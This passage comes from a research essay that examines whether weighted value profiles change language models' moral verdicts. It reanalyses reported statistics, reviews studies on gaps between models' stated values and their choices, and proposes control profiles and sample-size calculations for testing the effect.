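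Chance can't account for the difference, because the band contains 324 dilemmas and the average gap has a standard error of about 0.3 points. The 7-point minimum is generous because it assumes that the model's rate matches the share among these particular 32 commenters. A model that matched the forum's wider population would miss by about 10 points on an even split, because the human share also varies by chance.

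The overall gap of 8 points is possible but remarkably low, because it equals the noise floor for two samples of 32 from the same population. Taken literally, it means that DMP reproduced the forum's verdicts about as well as a fresh set of forum users would have. That is a lot to expect from a list of weighted values that may not fit the dilemma.

There are several innocent explanations for the 5 points:

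- **More answers per dilemma.** Russo and colleagues repeated their α experiments ten times. If they pooled the repetitions before calculating the gap, each dilemma had about 320 answers, and the minimum drops from 7 points to about 2.
- **Averaging before taking the difference.** If a model is 10 points too high on one dilemma and 10 points too low on another, the average gap is 10. But if the shares are averaged across dilemmas first, the errors cancel and the gap is zero.
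- **Probabilities instead of answers.** Reading the probability of "acceptable" directly from the model would remove the noise that comes from sampling its verdicts.

The figure could also be a simple slip. The number of "acceptable" answers for each dilemma would show which explanation is right.

Pooling would make the result possible but no more informative, because with 320 tosses per dilemma, a fair coin would also miss by only about 5 points in this band, the same as DMP. Even if the true error were 10 points, that would be a large improvement from 31, but results on the most divided dilemmas can't show whether the values caused the improvement.

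### What the concentration parameter adds

Russo and colleagues also tested five values of the concentration parameter α.

| Setting of α | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average verdict gap (points) | 18.2 | 13.7 | 8.0 | 11.6 | 14.2 |
| 95% confidence interval | ±0.7 | ±0.4 | ±0.2 | ±0.3 | ±0.4 |

All five settings of α beat the panel's 22 points, so the method's improvement doesn't depend on one lucky choice, though the size of the improvement does. The headline figure of 8 points comes from the best setting, and Russo and colleagues don't mention using separate data to choose it. If they chose α on the same dilemmas they used to report the result, the 11 points on the new dilemmas are a fairer estimate of how well the method works.

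They explain the U-shape by saying that a low α makes the topic distributions erratic, while a high α makes all topics look alike. This would suggest that the content of the profiles matters, because a profile suited to the topic works better than a general one.

Randomness could produce the same shape. At α = 1, a few values dominate each topic, so many of the profiles for a given dilemma would be nearly identical and add little variety to the answers. A higher α makes the profiles more diverse. If diverse profiles only make verdicts less predictable, the gap should first fall, then rise as the added noise begins to distort verdicts on the clear cases. The imaginary models above follow this pattern, with average gaps of 25, 14 and 26 points as the share of coin tosses rises from none to half to all.

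Neither account fits perfectly. The profiles at α = 50 are only somewhat more varied than those at α = 10, so a 6-point increase in the gap is hard to attribute to noise. But if the topic distributions came from thousands of real mentions, α should have made almost no difference.

How to interpret the narrow confidence intervals depends on what changed between repetitions. The published formula implies that each repetition drew new topic distributions from the Dirichlet prior. If so, family might dominate the profiles for money disputes in one run, and punctuality in the next. The average gap at α = 10 still stayed within a few tenths of a point, which would mean that it hardly mattered which values went with which topic. However, averaging over many topics would hide some of the effect, and the repetitions may have redrawn only the individual profiles.

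### The moral-foundation comparison

The moral-foundation profiles are the closest thing in the paper to a control. They used the same sampling procedure, so they should have closed the gap if any varying profile could, but they did not. Russo and colleagues conclude that the more specific values in DMP give the model better guidance.

Value profiles can also vary more than foundation profiles, because there are 34,220 ways to choose three values from 60 but only 20 ways to choose three foundations from six. Many of the foundation prompts for a dilemma would therefore have been alike, which would tend to make the model's answers vary less.

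The comparison shows that adding a profile is not enough by itself. It can't separate the effects of DMP's more specific values and its more varied prompts, because specificity and variety increased together. A fairer comparison would use 60 specific values in both conditions and change only whether they suit the topic.

### One answer that covers several views

Most people who ask a chatbot for moral advice see a single reply, so a method that produces different verdicts across 32 calls helps them little. Russo and colleagues listed this as a limitation in July 2025. The final paper adds DMP-Overton, a version that combines several sampled profiles into one rationale meant to reflect the range of reasonable views.

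To test it, they recruited 100 people online and showed each person five dilemmas. For each dilemma, participants read an ordinary model rationale and a DMP-Overton rationale in random order, without being told which was which. They rated both on five scales from 1 to 7, then chose the one they preferred.

| Question | Ordinary rationale | DMP-Overton | Reported p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflects several reasonable perspectives | 4.11 | 4.46 | below 0.001 |
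| Useful for making a judgment | 4.92 | 5.02 | 0.081 |
| Easy to understand | 5.18 | 5.24 | 0.19 |
| Respectful and unbiased | 5.31 | 5.34 | 0.42 |
| Consistent with basic ethical standards | 5.44 | 5.47 | 0.38 |
| Preferred overall | 48.4% | 51.6% | 0.032 |

Readers noticed the additional perspectives, and the answers didn't become significantly less clear or useful. That is a modest success for a method that has to fit several outlooks into one reply. But an improvement of 0.35 points is small for text written specifically to include several views, and the average is still only slightly above the middle of the scale. The study also didn't compare the method with an ordinary prompt asking for the main arguments on both sides, which might do just as well.

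The ratings also don't measure rationalisation. A reply could mention family, autonomy and the welfare of the narrator's children, yet use all three to defend the refusal. Participants rated whether an answer reflected several perspectives, but the study doesn't report which verdicts the two kinds of rationale supported.

Participants rated DMP-Overton higher for pluralism, but there is no good evidence that they preferred it. With 100 participants making five choices each, 51.6% is 258 of 500 choices, only eight more than an even split. A binomial test, which the appendix names as the method for preferences, gives a p-value of about 0.5, not the reported 0.032. To reach 0.032, DMP-Overton would have needed about 274 of the 500 choices, or the same 51.6% share of about 4,500. The main text instead names the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, but so small a lead would be unlikely to reach significance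 under that test either.

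## When models' stated values and their choices come apart

The published results on DMP don't show how often the model took new reasons from the profile but kept the same verdict. Other researchers have tested more directly whether models' choices match values. Some compare the values a model endorses with the advice it gives or the option it picks. Others state a value in the prompt and check whether the model's choice follows it. Their results conflict, partly because they count different things as a choice.

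### Endorsing a value and acting on it

In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) built 4,941 requests for advice by having GPT-4o rewrite 1,194 scenarios from existing datasets as casual messages that never name a value. In one, someone asks whether to warn shops about a failing corn crop even if the warning would crash prices.

Each model first rated ten values from Schwartz's theory, such as security and achievement, as ones to encourage, discourage or treat neutrally when advising this person. It then wrote advice without reasoning first and, in a separate run, wrote advice after four steps of reasoning. Two GPT-4.1 models labelled the values that each piece of advice encouraged or discouraged.

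The table shows how well the advice matched the values the model had endorsed, measured by macro-F1 on about a tenth of the scenarios. Macro-F1 gives rare labels as much weight as common ones and equals 1 for a perfect match.

| Model | Immediate advice | Advice after reasoning | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 | 0.303 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 | 0.307 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.477 | 0.432 | 0.284 |
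| Qwen3-8B | 0.442 | 0.399 | 0.302 |

All the scores are closer to random labelling than to a perfect match. But much of the gap may come from what the advice leaves out. The researchers also measured the distance between the two sets of labels:

D = (1/2K) Σ_k |v_k − a_k|

Here K is the number of values (ten), and v_k and a_k are the labels for value k in the model's ratings and in its advice, scored +1, 0 or −1. For GPT-4o's immediate advice, D averaged 0.17, or about 3.4 steps out of a possible 20. Leaving an endorsed value out of the advice counts as one step, and advising against it counts as two. Omitting three or four endorsed values, as short advice easily might, would therefore produce a gap this large. Labelling errors also add to the gap, since the GPT labels agreed only fairly well with human ones (Cohen's kappa of 0.62, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

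*Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared ten models with 47 people and found that, in both groups, decisions matched the values they endorsed only to a limited extent. An imperfect match is therefore not enough to show that a model's stated values are meaningless.

The size of the gap also depends on how researchers ask. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, had 24 models compare 16 values in pairs and then decide 3,000 dilemmas in which those values conflicted. They ranked each model's values by its statements and, separately, by its choices. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation between the two rankings was about 0.2 when it had to pick a side every time, and about 0.7 when it could answer "depends" or "equal" in the value comparisons. The correlation rose because only the model's firmer preferences counted.

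When the dilemmas allowed the same neutral answers, many models made few clear choices, and their correlation fell close to zero or below. DMP forces a verdict of "acceptable" or "unacceptable", so some of its verdicts may come from models that would have answered "it depends" if allowed. A small change to the prompt could flip such a verdict, even if the change had nothing to do with values.

### Whether reasoning first helps

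Rakshit and colleagues found that reasoning before answering brought advice closer to the model's values only in Gemini 3 Flash, and lowered the match in the other three models. The researchers use the term "pseudo-deliberation" for reasoning that looks principled but doesn't carry over into action. In GPT-4o, values such as power and achievement often appeared in the reasoning but not in the advice.

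The lower scores show that reasoning made the models less consistent with their first ratings, but this doesn't necessarily mean the reasoning was a pretence. Considering a value and deciding against it is a normal part of deliberation, and a person who thinks longer may have good reasons to depart from what they said earlier.

To repair the mismatch, the researchers built a system that compares GPT-4o's text with the values it endorsed, plans corrections and rewrites the text. Rewriting the final advice twice raised the match from 0.45 to 0.58. Rewriting the reasoning twice and then generating new advice raised it only from 0.43 to 0.44.

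This contrast is probably exaggerated, because the system kept a rewrite of the advice only if it scored at least as well on the same labelling method that the researchers used for the final results. Human judges saw a smaller difference. In blind comparisons with the original advice, excluding ties, they preferred the rewritten advice 65–68% of the time and advice based on repaired reasoning 57–60% of the time. Rewriting the advice still worked better than repairing the reasoning, as one would expect if the advice depended only loosely on the written reasoning. Researchers can test that dependence directly by changing the reasoning text.

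Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, looked for a mismatch within single answers. They gave 13 models six classic dilemmas, including whether a man may steal a drug to save his wife, and collected more than 600 responses. They then used language models to sort the responses into the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment, through following social rules, to applying universal principles.

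The two highest stages accounted for 86% of the models' responses, compared with about 20% of people's. For most models, the stage of the argument and the stage of the choice were associated. Cramér's V, which measures association from 0 to 1, was 0.61. But some models combined high-stage arguments with choices that the researchers considered more typical of lower stages. The mismatch was largest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B.

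This is weaker evidence of incoherence than it may seem, because Kohlberg's stages describe how people justify a decision, and people at the same stage can decide either way about stealing the drug. A model can therefore appeal to universal principles and still decide against stealing the drug without contradicting itself. It is more certain that elevated moral language is a poor predictor of a model's choice, because the models used it almost everywhere.

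The mismatch was smallest in DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-235B Thinking, two large models trained to reason at length. This result is more consistent with the improvement in Gemini 3 Flash than with the decline in the other three models. Training a model to reason may help when prompting it to reason does not, though neither study isolated the effect of training.

### Stating a preference and counting choices

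The best evidence that values in a prompt can change a decision comes from an older experiment in *Right vs. Right* (Yuan, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2024), which tested 20 models on 1,730 dilemmas. Each dilemma has two options that serve competing values. In one, a woman learns that her brother is cheating on his wife and can either urge him to confess, which serves truth, or keep his secret, which serves loyalty.

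The researchers recorded each model's choice, then changed the prompt and measured the flip rate, the share of choices that switched. They set the temperature to 0 to limit random variation.

| Change to the prompt | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| State that the other value matters more | 71% | 78% | 83% |
| Show examples that favour the other value (best result) | 40% | 43% | 44% |
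| Add a bad outcome to the chosen option and a good one to the alternative | 6% | 9–10% | 9–10% |

Noise can't explain the results in the top row. For example, reversing the order of the options changed only about 4% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's choices. These models therefore changed their decisions as well as their reasons.

However, when one option is to keep a secret, a statement that loyalty matters more than truth almost specifies the answer, because the model only has to match the preferred value to the option that serves it. When the model had to infer the preference from examples, the flip rate fell by about half. A DMP profile is harder to apply than Yuan and colleagues' explicit statement, because it names several values and the model must work out which verdict they favour.

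*DailyDilemmas* (Chiu, Jiang and Choi, 2024) reports a much less encouraging result for GPT-4-turbo. Its dataset has 1,360 everyday dilemmas, each with two possible actions, and lists the values behind each action. For example, a guest who eats a dish they dislike shows care for the friend who cooked it, while a guest who declines shows honesty. The researchers took value conflicts from OpenAI's published principles for its models and wrote system prompts that favoured one side or the other. For the principle on protecting privacy, prompts favouring privacy and prompts favouring disclosure both moved the model's choices towards privacy.

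The prompts changed the choices, but not in the instructed direction. Comparing only the choices with and without a prompt would have made both changes look like successful steering. However, the counts are small. Before steering, the values on the side of privacy had a weighted count of 6 and the opposing values 7.5, so a few different choices could reverse the order.

The two experiments differ in several ways, including the models they used, but a likely reason for their different results is that one gave clearer instructions. Yuan and colleagues told the model which of two values should take priority, while Chiu and colleagues gave general guidance for situations in which several people's values were at stake.

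More recent work suggests that the number of values matters too. When Mahajan and colleagues put each model's own ranking of 16 values into the system prompt, its choices didn't reliably move closer to that ranking, and the Claude models' choices moved further from it. They cite earlier work by Liu and colleagues in which this kind of prompt improved the match by about 23% with three values but only 4% with six. These studies used different values and dilemmas, so the number of values may not be the only cause. Still, the results are a good reason to give a model three relevant values instead of scores for all 60 in DMP's list.

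### When the words change more than the choices

A newer study, *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), seems to show that models follow assigned roles almost completely. It tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on scenarios in which two values conflict. In one, a country plans a dam that would give it control over a region's water but cause droughts downstream. The models answered both neutrally and in two roles, as a strategist seeking state power and as an environmentalist.

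The researchers tested each model on ten values, checking whether each value was strongest in the answers of the persona that favoured it, weaker in the neutral answers and weakest in the answers of the persona that opposed it. This order held for 93 of the 100 model-value pairs. Random ordering would have produced it in about 17.

The study measured how answers were worded, not what they recommended. GPT-4o read each answer and rated, from 1 to 6, how much its author resembled someone guided by the value. An answer that emphasized national strength but recommended postponing the dam could still score highly for power. The prompt asked for "advice or decision", so the recommendations probably changed in many cases, but we can't tell from the published scores how often. A model that changed only its arguments could also have followed the assigned perspective in 93 of 100 pairs.

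In a bachelor's thesis from Delft University of Technology, *Virtue Profiles and Value-Aligned Actions in Language Model Decision-Making*, Schnell (2026) recorded choices as well as stated values. Schnell gave one model, Gemma 4 26B, 40 profiles with scores from 1 to 5 for courage, temperance, justice and wisdom. For each of 616 scenarios, Schnell asked the model in one prompt whether it endorsed a value, and in another to choose from six actions, three that served the value and three that went against it.

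With profiles low in virtue, the model rejected the value but still chose an action that served it in 61.7% of scenarios. Without a profile, this happened in 8.8%. Schnell's figures also allow an estimate of how often the model chose an action that served the value, whatever it said. The F1 score is

F1 = 2a / (2a + m)

where a is the share of scenarios in which the model both endorsed the value and acted on it, and m is the share in which its statement and action disagreed. Without a profile, F1 was 0.811 and m was 28.9%, so a was about 62%. Adding the 8.8% in which the model acted on a value it had rejected gives 71%. With the low-virtue profiles, F1 was 0.215 and m was 64.1%, so a was about 9%. Adding the 61.7% again gives about 71%.

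The model's statements about values therefore changed greatly to match the profiles, but the overall share of value-serving actions barely changed. Choices in individual scenarios may have switched in both directions and cancelled out. The thesis covers only one model, and a profile low in courage and wisdom doesn't clearly imply anything about a choice involving, say, politeness.

Schnell concludes that more balanced profiles changed how strongly the model acted on a value, because the distance between its statements and its actions fell by 20.5%. But the distance could also shrink without any change in the model's actions if a moderate profile changed its stated answer from "strongly agree" to "agree".

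### Reading verdicts and reasons together

These studies suggest looking at verdicts and reasons at the same time. The table compares a model's answers with and without a given profile.

| | Reasons stay the same | Reasons change |
|---|---|---|
| **Verdict stays the same** | The profile had no visible effect, or it resembled what the model already cites. | The model rationalised its original verdict, or the new values support the same verdict. |
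| **Verdict changes** | The values had an effect that the reasons don't mention, or something else in the prompt changed the verdict. | The values guided the verdict, or the verdict changed for another reason and the model wrote reasons to suit it. |

"Stays the same" refers here to rates over repeated calls with one profile, because totals over many profiles can hide changes in opposite directions.

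A model might usually judge it acceptable for the narrator to refuse to pay for a brother's degree, citing autonomy. If its verdict and reasons stay the same when it is given a value profile, it may have ignored the profile. But if the profile is mostly about autonomy, a model that followed it would also give the same answer, so that profile can't show whether the model followed it or ignored it.

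The model might instead start to condemn the refusal while still writing only about autonomy. Its written reasons would then reveal little about why the verdict changed. A long list of scores might have made the model stricter, or the weight on family might have influenced the verdict without being mentioned. This mismatch should be uncommon with DMP because its prompt encourages the model to cite the profile.

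Even when a model's stated values and verdicts both change to match a profile, the values may not have caused the new verdict. For example, a model given a profile that emphasizes family might condemn a refusal and explain that family comes first. If any profile would have made the model stricter, the mention of family might only be a plausible explanation for a change with another cause. Prompts that push in opposite directions can help rule this out. Comparing the model's reasons with human ones can then show whether people who hold those values judge the same way.

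The remaining combination, new reasons for an unchanged verdict, is the one Russo and colleagues worry about. It is also the easiest to misread.

### Verdicts that several values support

Suppose someone steals from a collection for a sick colleague. People who care most about honesty, fairness or compassion will all condemn the theft. A model given each of these values in turn should therefore produce different rationales for the same verdict. It would have reached that verdict without any profile, but each rationale could still be a sound argument for it.

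Philosophers call an outcome overdetermined when it has more than one sufficient cause. Removing one cause then makes no difference, even if that cause was at work, so a test that only checks whether the profile changed the verdict would wrongly count such cases as rationalisation. A better test is whether the model keeps its verdict under values that favour the opposite one. If it calls an act acceptable both with a profile that supports the act and with one that weighs clearly against it, at least one of the two rationales is a rationalisation.

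At least 90% of people agree on about a fifth of the dilemmas in the Moral Dilemma Dataset. On these, most profiles should lead to the majority verdict, though for different reasons. Counting every unchanged verdict as a rationalisation would therefore make DMP look worse than it is, and would reward a method that changed verdicts at random.

A dilemma can separate rationalisation from overdetermination only if the values in the profile favour a different verdict from the model's baseline. One way to check this is to give each value v a sign s_v, which is +1 if the value favours "acceptable", −1 if it favours "unacceptable", and 0 if it could support either or has no bearing on the case. With w_v as the value's weight in the profile, the profile's overall direction is

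S = Σ_v w_v s_v

A profile might weight family at 0.5, autonomy at 0.3 and compassion at 0.2. In the original dilemma, the narrator has two children, so family and compassion could each support paying or refusing, and both get a sign of 0. Only autonomy has a clear direction, so S is +0.3. A model that accepts the refusal and writes warmly about family may still be following the profile.

If we remove the children from the story and the narrator wants the money for a year of travel, family and compassion both favour helping the brother. With the same profile, S becomes −0.5 + 0.3 − 0.2 = −0.4. If the model accepts the refusal just as often and now cites family as its reason, rationalisation is a much better explanation.

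Several people should assign the signs independently before anyone sees the model's answers, because people can easily find a connection between a value and a verdict afterwards. The sum is crude because it assumes that every value with a sign bears equally on the case, so profiles with S close to zero are best left out. The value lists in *DailyDilemmas* could help to find suitable cases, but GPT-4 wrote them, so people would need to check them.

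Choosing dilemmas on which people disagree is not enough, because people can split evenly when they apply the same value differently, as the commenters did with concern for the narrator's children, or when some are stricter than others. The two-option dilemmas in *Right vs. Right* are closer to what is needed, since each option serves a different value and the prompt can favour the option the model didn't choose.

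A test should also cover several pairs of values. Yuan and colleagues found that models chose truth over loyalty in 93% of the cases where their preferences were stable, yet almost always followed an instruction about which of the two mattered more. The models chose the community over the individual in 72% of such cases, but followed instructions about that pair only about 60% of the time. A strong default preference therefore did not mean that a model would resist instructions, and a test that used only truth and loyalty would have greatly overstated how responsive the models were to values.

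## Testing whether the verdict depends on the profile

The direct way to test whether a verdict depends on a value profile is to change the profile, keep the rest of the prompt fixed, and compare how often the model answers "acceptable". This needs dilemmas on which different profiles favour different verdicts. The full test has six steps:

1. Estimate the baseline verdict from repeated calls without a profile.
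2. Run the baseline again, to see how far the rate moves by chance.
3. Add the real profile.
4. Replace it with control profiles, which have the same format but different content.
5. Raise the weight of one value in steps.
6. Swap the order of the answer options, reword the question, and check that the effect remains.

### The baseline and its noise

The baseline prompt should differ from the profile prompt as little as possible, because the form of a prompt can matter more than its content. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva removed the instructions and answer categories and sent models only the dilemma, 55% of verdicts changed. The share of verdicts that blamed only the narrator fell from 38% to 9%. A second model inferred those verdicts from free text, which adds some error. Even so, anyone who compared DMP with such a loose baseline would attribute changes caused by the format to the profiles.

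Huang and Zhang (2026) made a much stricter comparison in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*. They studied whether 11 models would abandon a moral verdict when a user disagreed with it. They ran each conversation with and without the user's objection, keeping everything else identical, then subtracted the share of verdicts that changed without the objection from the share that changed with it.

DMP makes this harder, since an instruction to judge by a profile is meaningless without a profile. A study therefore needs one prompt with neither the profile nor the instruction, to get the baseline verdict, and another with the instruction and an irrelevant profile, to show how the format alone affects the verdict.

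The second baseline run shows how much two runs can differ by chance. With 32 calls per run, the difference is about 10 points on an evenly balanced dilemma.

### Control profiles

Each control keeps part of the real profile and changes the rest.

| Control | How to make it | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | Use the profiles sampled for another dilemma | Whether profiles have to suit the dilemma |
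| Random | Keep the weights but assign them to values picked evenly from all 60 | Whether the human value frequencies matter |
| Reversed | Keep the values but give the highest weight to the least important one | Whether the verdict follows the ranking |
| Irrelevant | Score hobbies or foods in the same format and at the same length | Whether added text alone moves the verdict |

The shuffled control tests the claim that DMP is topic-sensitive. If shuffling the profiles among dilemmas leaves the verdict gap at 8 points, matching profiles to dilemmas had no effect on the gap. The model may have ignored the content of the profiles, or the profiles may never have suited their topics, which is likely if the program drew them from the prior.

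A model that follows profiles perfectly will also follow random ones, so its verdicts should still vary with the profile, but they should match people's verdicts less well. Using random profiles as a control therefore tests whether human data improves the profiles, but provides little evidence about whether the model uses them.

Reversing the weights is the most informative control, provided it changes which verdict the profile favours. In the version of the brother's dilemma without children, where only autonomy favours the refusal, the profile with family at 0.5, autonomy at 0.3 and compassion at 0.2 had an overall direction of −0.4. Reversing the weights gives −0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5, which is also −0.4, so a model that followed both profiles would give the same verdict. With family at 0.7 and autonomy at 0.3, reversal changes the direction from −0.4 to +0.4, and the verdict should change.

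In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) used a reversal of this kind in 50 medical dilemmas, each with two defensible recommendations. In one, doctors can keep a very premature baby on a ventilator, as the parents wish, or switch to comfort care. The researchers identified the phrases that expressed values in each case and reworded them to five different degrees. They also wrote versions with the opposite meaning, so that a patient who had preferred one treatment now preferred the other. Three models then gave ten recommendations for each version.

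| Version of the case | Answers that differed from the model's usual recommendation |
|---|---|
| Original text, run again | 3% |
| Reworded value phrases | under 9% |
| Reversed value phrases | 23% |

Rewording had little effect on the recommendations, even when it aimed to replace every word of a phrase, but reversing the meaning had a large effect. A profile study should look for the same pattern. This result doesn't show that profiles work, because the reversal changed the facts of the case, and a model could respond to a patient's wishes while ignoring a profile. Chandak and colleagues leave steering by profile to future research. Their result also suggests that the effects of profiles may be modest, since 77% of recommendations stayed the same after the reversal.

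The irrelevant profile is needed because some models respond to text that has nothing to do with the question. Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, asked models which of two groups of people to save from death, and sometimes added a sentence about a survey in which people preferred saving one of the groups. In the control version, the survey found that one group listened to more jazz. For most models, relevant sentences moved the choice more than twice as much as irrelevant ones. But without reasoning, Llama 3.3 70B responded more strongly to the jazz survey than to the one about whom to save. Adding an incorrect sum to the prompt lowered GPT-5.2's preference for saving poor people over rich people by about 11 points.

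### Raising one value in steps

If a value affects the verdict, giving it more weight should move the verdict further. A researcher could set the weight of family to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and give the remaining weight to a value with no bearing on the case, such as punctuality. If the remaining weight went to a relevant value, such as autonomy, two relevant values would change at once.

A simple way to summarise the response is to fit a line to the log-odds:

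ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b·w

Here p is the share of "acceptable" answers, w is the weight of family, and b is the slope. Log-odds are useful because the same influence changes a rate less when the rate is near 0 or 100%. An increase of 1 in the log-odds raises a rate of 50% to 73%, but a rate of 5% only to about 12%. In the childless version of the dilemma, family counts against the refusal, so b should be negative.

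A slope is a fair summary only if the response is roughly a straight line. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) checked this in a small Llama model, after strengthening moral concepts by altering the model's internal activity instead of its prompt. It accepted a slope only if a line explained at least 90% of the variation. For care, fairness and sanctity, the line explained more than 97%.

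Prompts may produce a less regular response. Kim and colleagues prompted ten models to answer as someone who strongly rejects, slightly rejects, slightly holds or strongly holds a given value, then scored the resulting texts. Conformity scores hardly changed, whether the prompt called for more or less of it. Hedonism scores rose when the prompt called for more but barely fell when it called for less. When prompts included five values, the one with the highest target largely determined the result. The verdict may therefore change only where family's weight overtakes its rival's. That would still be good evidence that the verdict depends on the profile. A jump between weights of 0 and 0.25, with no change afterwards, would instead suggest that the model responds to the mention of family but not to its weight.

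Those scores measured wording rather than verdicts, and wording is easy to steer. When Zhang and colleagues told two models to prioritize a particular value, the models expressed that value most strongly in all 20 combinations of model and value.

### What each explanation predicts

DMP's smaller verdict gap could come from the values, from more varied answers, or from a stricter model. Rationalisation may still lie behind many individual verdicts. The table shows what each of these four would produce on its own. It assumes a dilemma in which loyalty counts against an act and autonomy counts for it, and a model that usually accepts the act.

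| Comparison | Values guide the verdict | Rationalisation | Only more variety | Only more strictness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty profile against autonomy profile | Fewer acceptances with loyalty | Both at the baseline rate | Both closer to 50% | Both below the baseline rate |
| Reversed weights | Opposite effect | No effect | Same effect as the real profile | Same effect as the real profile |
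| Irrelevant profile | Little effect | No effect | Possibly as large as the real effect | Possibly as large as the real effect |
| Rising weight on loyalty | Steady fall, or a drop where loyalty overtakes its rival | Flat | No trend | No trend |

Real results will probably mix these patterns, but two calculations help to separate them. Suppose a model accepts the act 90% of the time at baseline, 80% with an autonomy profile and 40% with a loyalty profile. The 40-point difference between the two profiles measures the effect of their content. Their average is 60%, and the 30-point drop from the baseline measures how much stricter or more changeable the model becomes with any profile. A study that compared only the loyalty profile with the baseline would report a 50-point effect and attribute all of it to loyalty.

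### When equal totals hide different models

The verdict gap can't detect any of this, because it uses only the total. Suppose we pair the refusal to pay for the brother's degree with 32 profiles, half favouring loyalty and half favouring autonomy. The table shows how many of the resulting answers accept the refusal.

| | 16 loyalty profiles | 16 autonomy profiles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 | 14 | 16 of 32 |
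| Model B | 8 | 8 | 16 of 32 |

If people also split evenly, both models have a verdict gap of zero, even though model A's verdict depends heavily on the profile and model B's is effectively random.

Mutual information expresses the difference as a number. It measures how much a profile reduces uncertainty about the verdict:

I(V; P) = H(V) − H(V | P)

V is the verdict and P is the type of profile. H is the entropy in bits, −Σ p log₂ p, and H(V | P) is the average entropy of the verdict once the type of profile is known.

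Both models accept the refusal half the time, so H(V) is 1 bit for each. For model A, the rates are 2 in 16 with loyalty and 14 in 16 with autonomy. Each type of profile therefore leaves an entropy of

−0.125 log₂ 0.125 − 0.875 log₂ 0.875 = 0.54 bits

and the mutual information is 1 − 0.54 = 0.46 bits. For model B, the verdict is as uncertain with the profile as without it, so the mutual information is 1 − 1 = 0. The maximum here is 1 bit, which would mean that the type of profile fully determined the verdict. If model A's verdicts had nothing to do with the profiles, a split this uneven would occur about once in 20,000 tries.

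Mutual information doesn't show which way the verdicts moved. A model that accepted the refusal for 14 loyalty profiles and 2 autonomy profiles would also score 0.46 bits, though it would be applying the values backwards. Results should therefore also include the signed difference between the two acceptance rates, which shows whether the verdicts moved as the values suggest.

The calculation also fails if every profile counts as its own type. DMP calls the model once per profile, so each distinct profile has only one verdict and seems to predict it perfectly. Models A and B would then both score 1 bit. To avoid this, researchers can group profiles by the verdict they favour, as in the example, or call the model many times with each profile.

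Small samples also inflate the estimate, by about 0.02 bits for a table like this one. Reassigning the profile labels at random a few thousand times shows how much mutual information would appear by chance, and requires no further model calls.

### How many answers the test needs

Model A is an easy case. If a third model accepted the refusal for 6 loyalty profiles and 10 autonomy profiles, the difference would be 25 points, but chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 29% of the time. A test with 32 calls on one dilemma can detect only very strong effects.

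The usual formula for comparing two rates, p₁ and p₂, gives the number of calls needed in each condition:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The constant 7.85 corresponds to a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

| Shift in the share of "acceptable" | Calls per condition |
|---|---|
| 10 points (45% to 55%) | about 390 |
| 20 points (40% to 60%) | about 95 |
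| 30 points (35% to 65%) | about 40 |

Shifts near 0 or 100% take fewer calls to detect, about 150 for a fall from 94% to 84%. But a test with a baseline, a repeat of the baseline, the real profile and four controls has seven conditions, so at 390 calls each it takes 2,730 calls for a single dilemma. The result would apply only to that dilemma, which might be unusual.

It makes more sense to ask fewer times about more dilemmas and pool the results. The effects have to point the same way before they can be averaged, because a loyalty profile should lower acceptance in some dilemmas and raise it in others:

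E = (1/D) Σ_i d_i (p_i,profile − p_i,control)

D is the number of dilemmas, and d_i is +1 if the profile favours "acceptable" in dilemma i and −1 if it favours "unacceptable". Without d_i, real effects in opposite directions would cancel out. Averaging the absolute differences instead would show an effect even when the profile has none, because with ten calls per condition, chance alone produces an average absolute difference of about 18 points on evenly balanced dilemmas.

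The number of dilemmas needed depends on how much the effect varies between them. If the true effects have a standard deviation of 20 points, about 70 dilemmas with ten calls each are enough to detect an average effect of 10 points. That is roughly 700 calls per condition, more than the 390 needed for a single dilemma, but the result covers a whole class of dilemmas. The margin of error should come from resampling dilemmas rather than individual answers, because ten answers to one dilemma are weak evidence of how the model would treat another.

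Chandak and colleagues pooled their cases in a way that also estimates the weight of each value:

ln(p_i / (1 − p_i)) = Σ_v w_v Δ_iv

Here p_i is how often a model picks the first option in case i. The score Δ_iv, from −2 to +2, is how much better the first option serves value v than the second does. The fitted weights w_v show which values the model tends to favour in its choices. A profile study could fit the weights once with loyalty profiles and once with autonomy profiles, and check whether loyalty's weight is higher with the loyalty profiles.

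The weakness of this approach is that someone has to label the cases. When physicians relabelled the medical dilemmas, pairs of them agreed on only 59% of the labels on average. The new labels changed the top-ranked value for six of the 12 models. The simple average E measures less, but it needs only a judgment about which verdict the whole profile favours.

### Pushing the verdict both ways

Blandfort and colleagues tested five models with paired cues. They ran each choice with no cue, with a cue that favoured option A, and with the same cue rewritten to favour option B. The cues were short, such as a user's stated preference, a survey result or a few example answers. The choices came from a task about whom to save, the *DailyDilemmas* dataset, and BBQ, a test of social bias. They counterbalanced the order of the options on the rescue task.

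| Task | Average shift from a cue (points) | Drift between two baseline runs (points) | Significant effects opposite to the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom to save | 15.0 | 1.1 | 17.7% |
| BBQ | 17.7 | 1.7 | 10.5% |
| DailyDilemmas | 12.3 | 2.5 | 0.2% |

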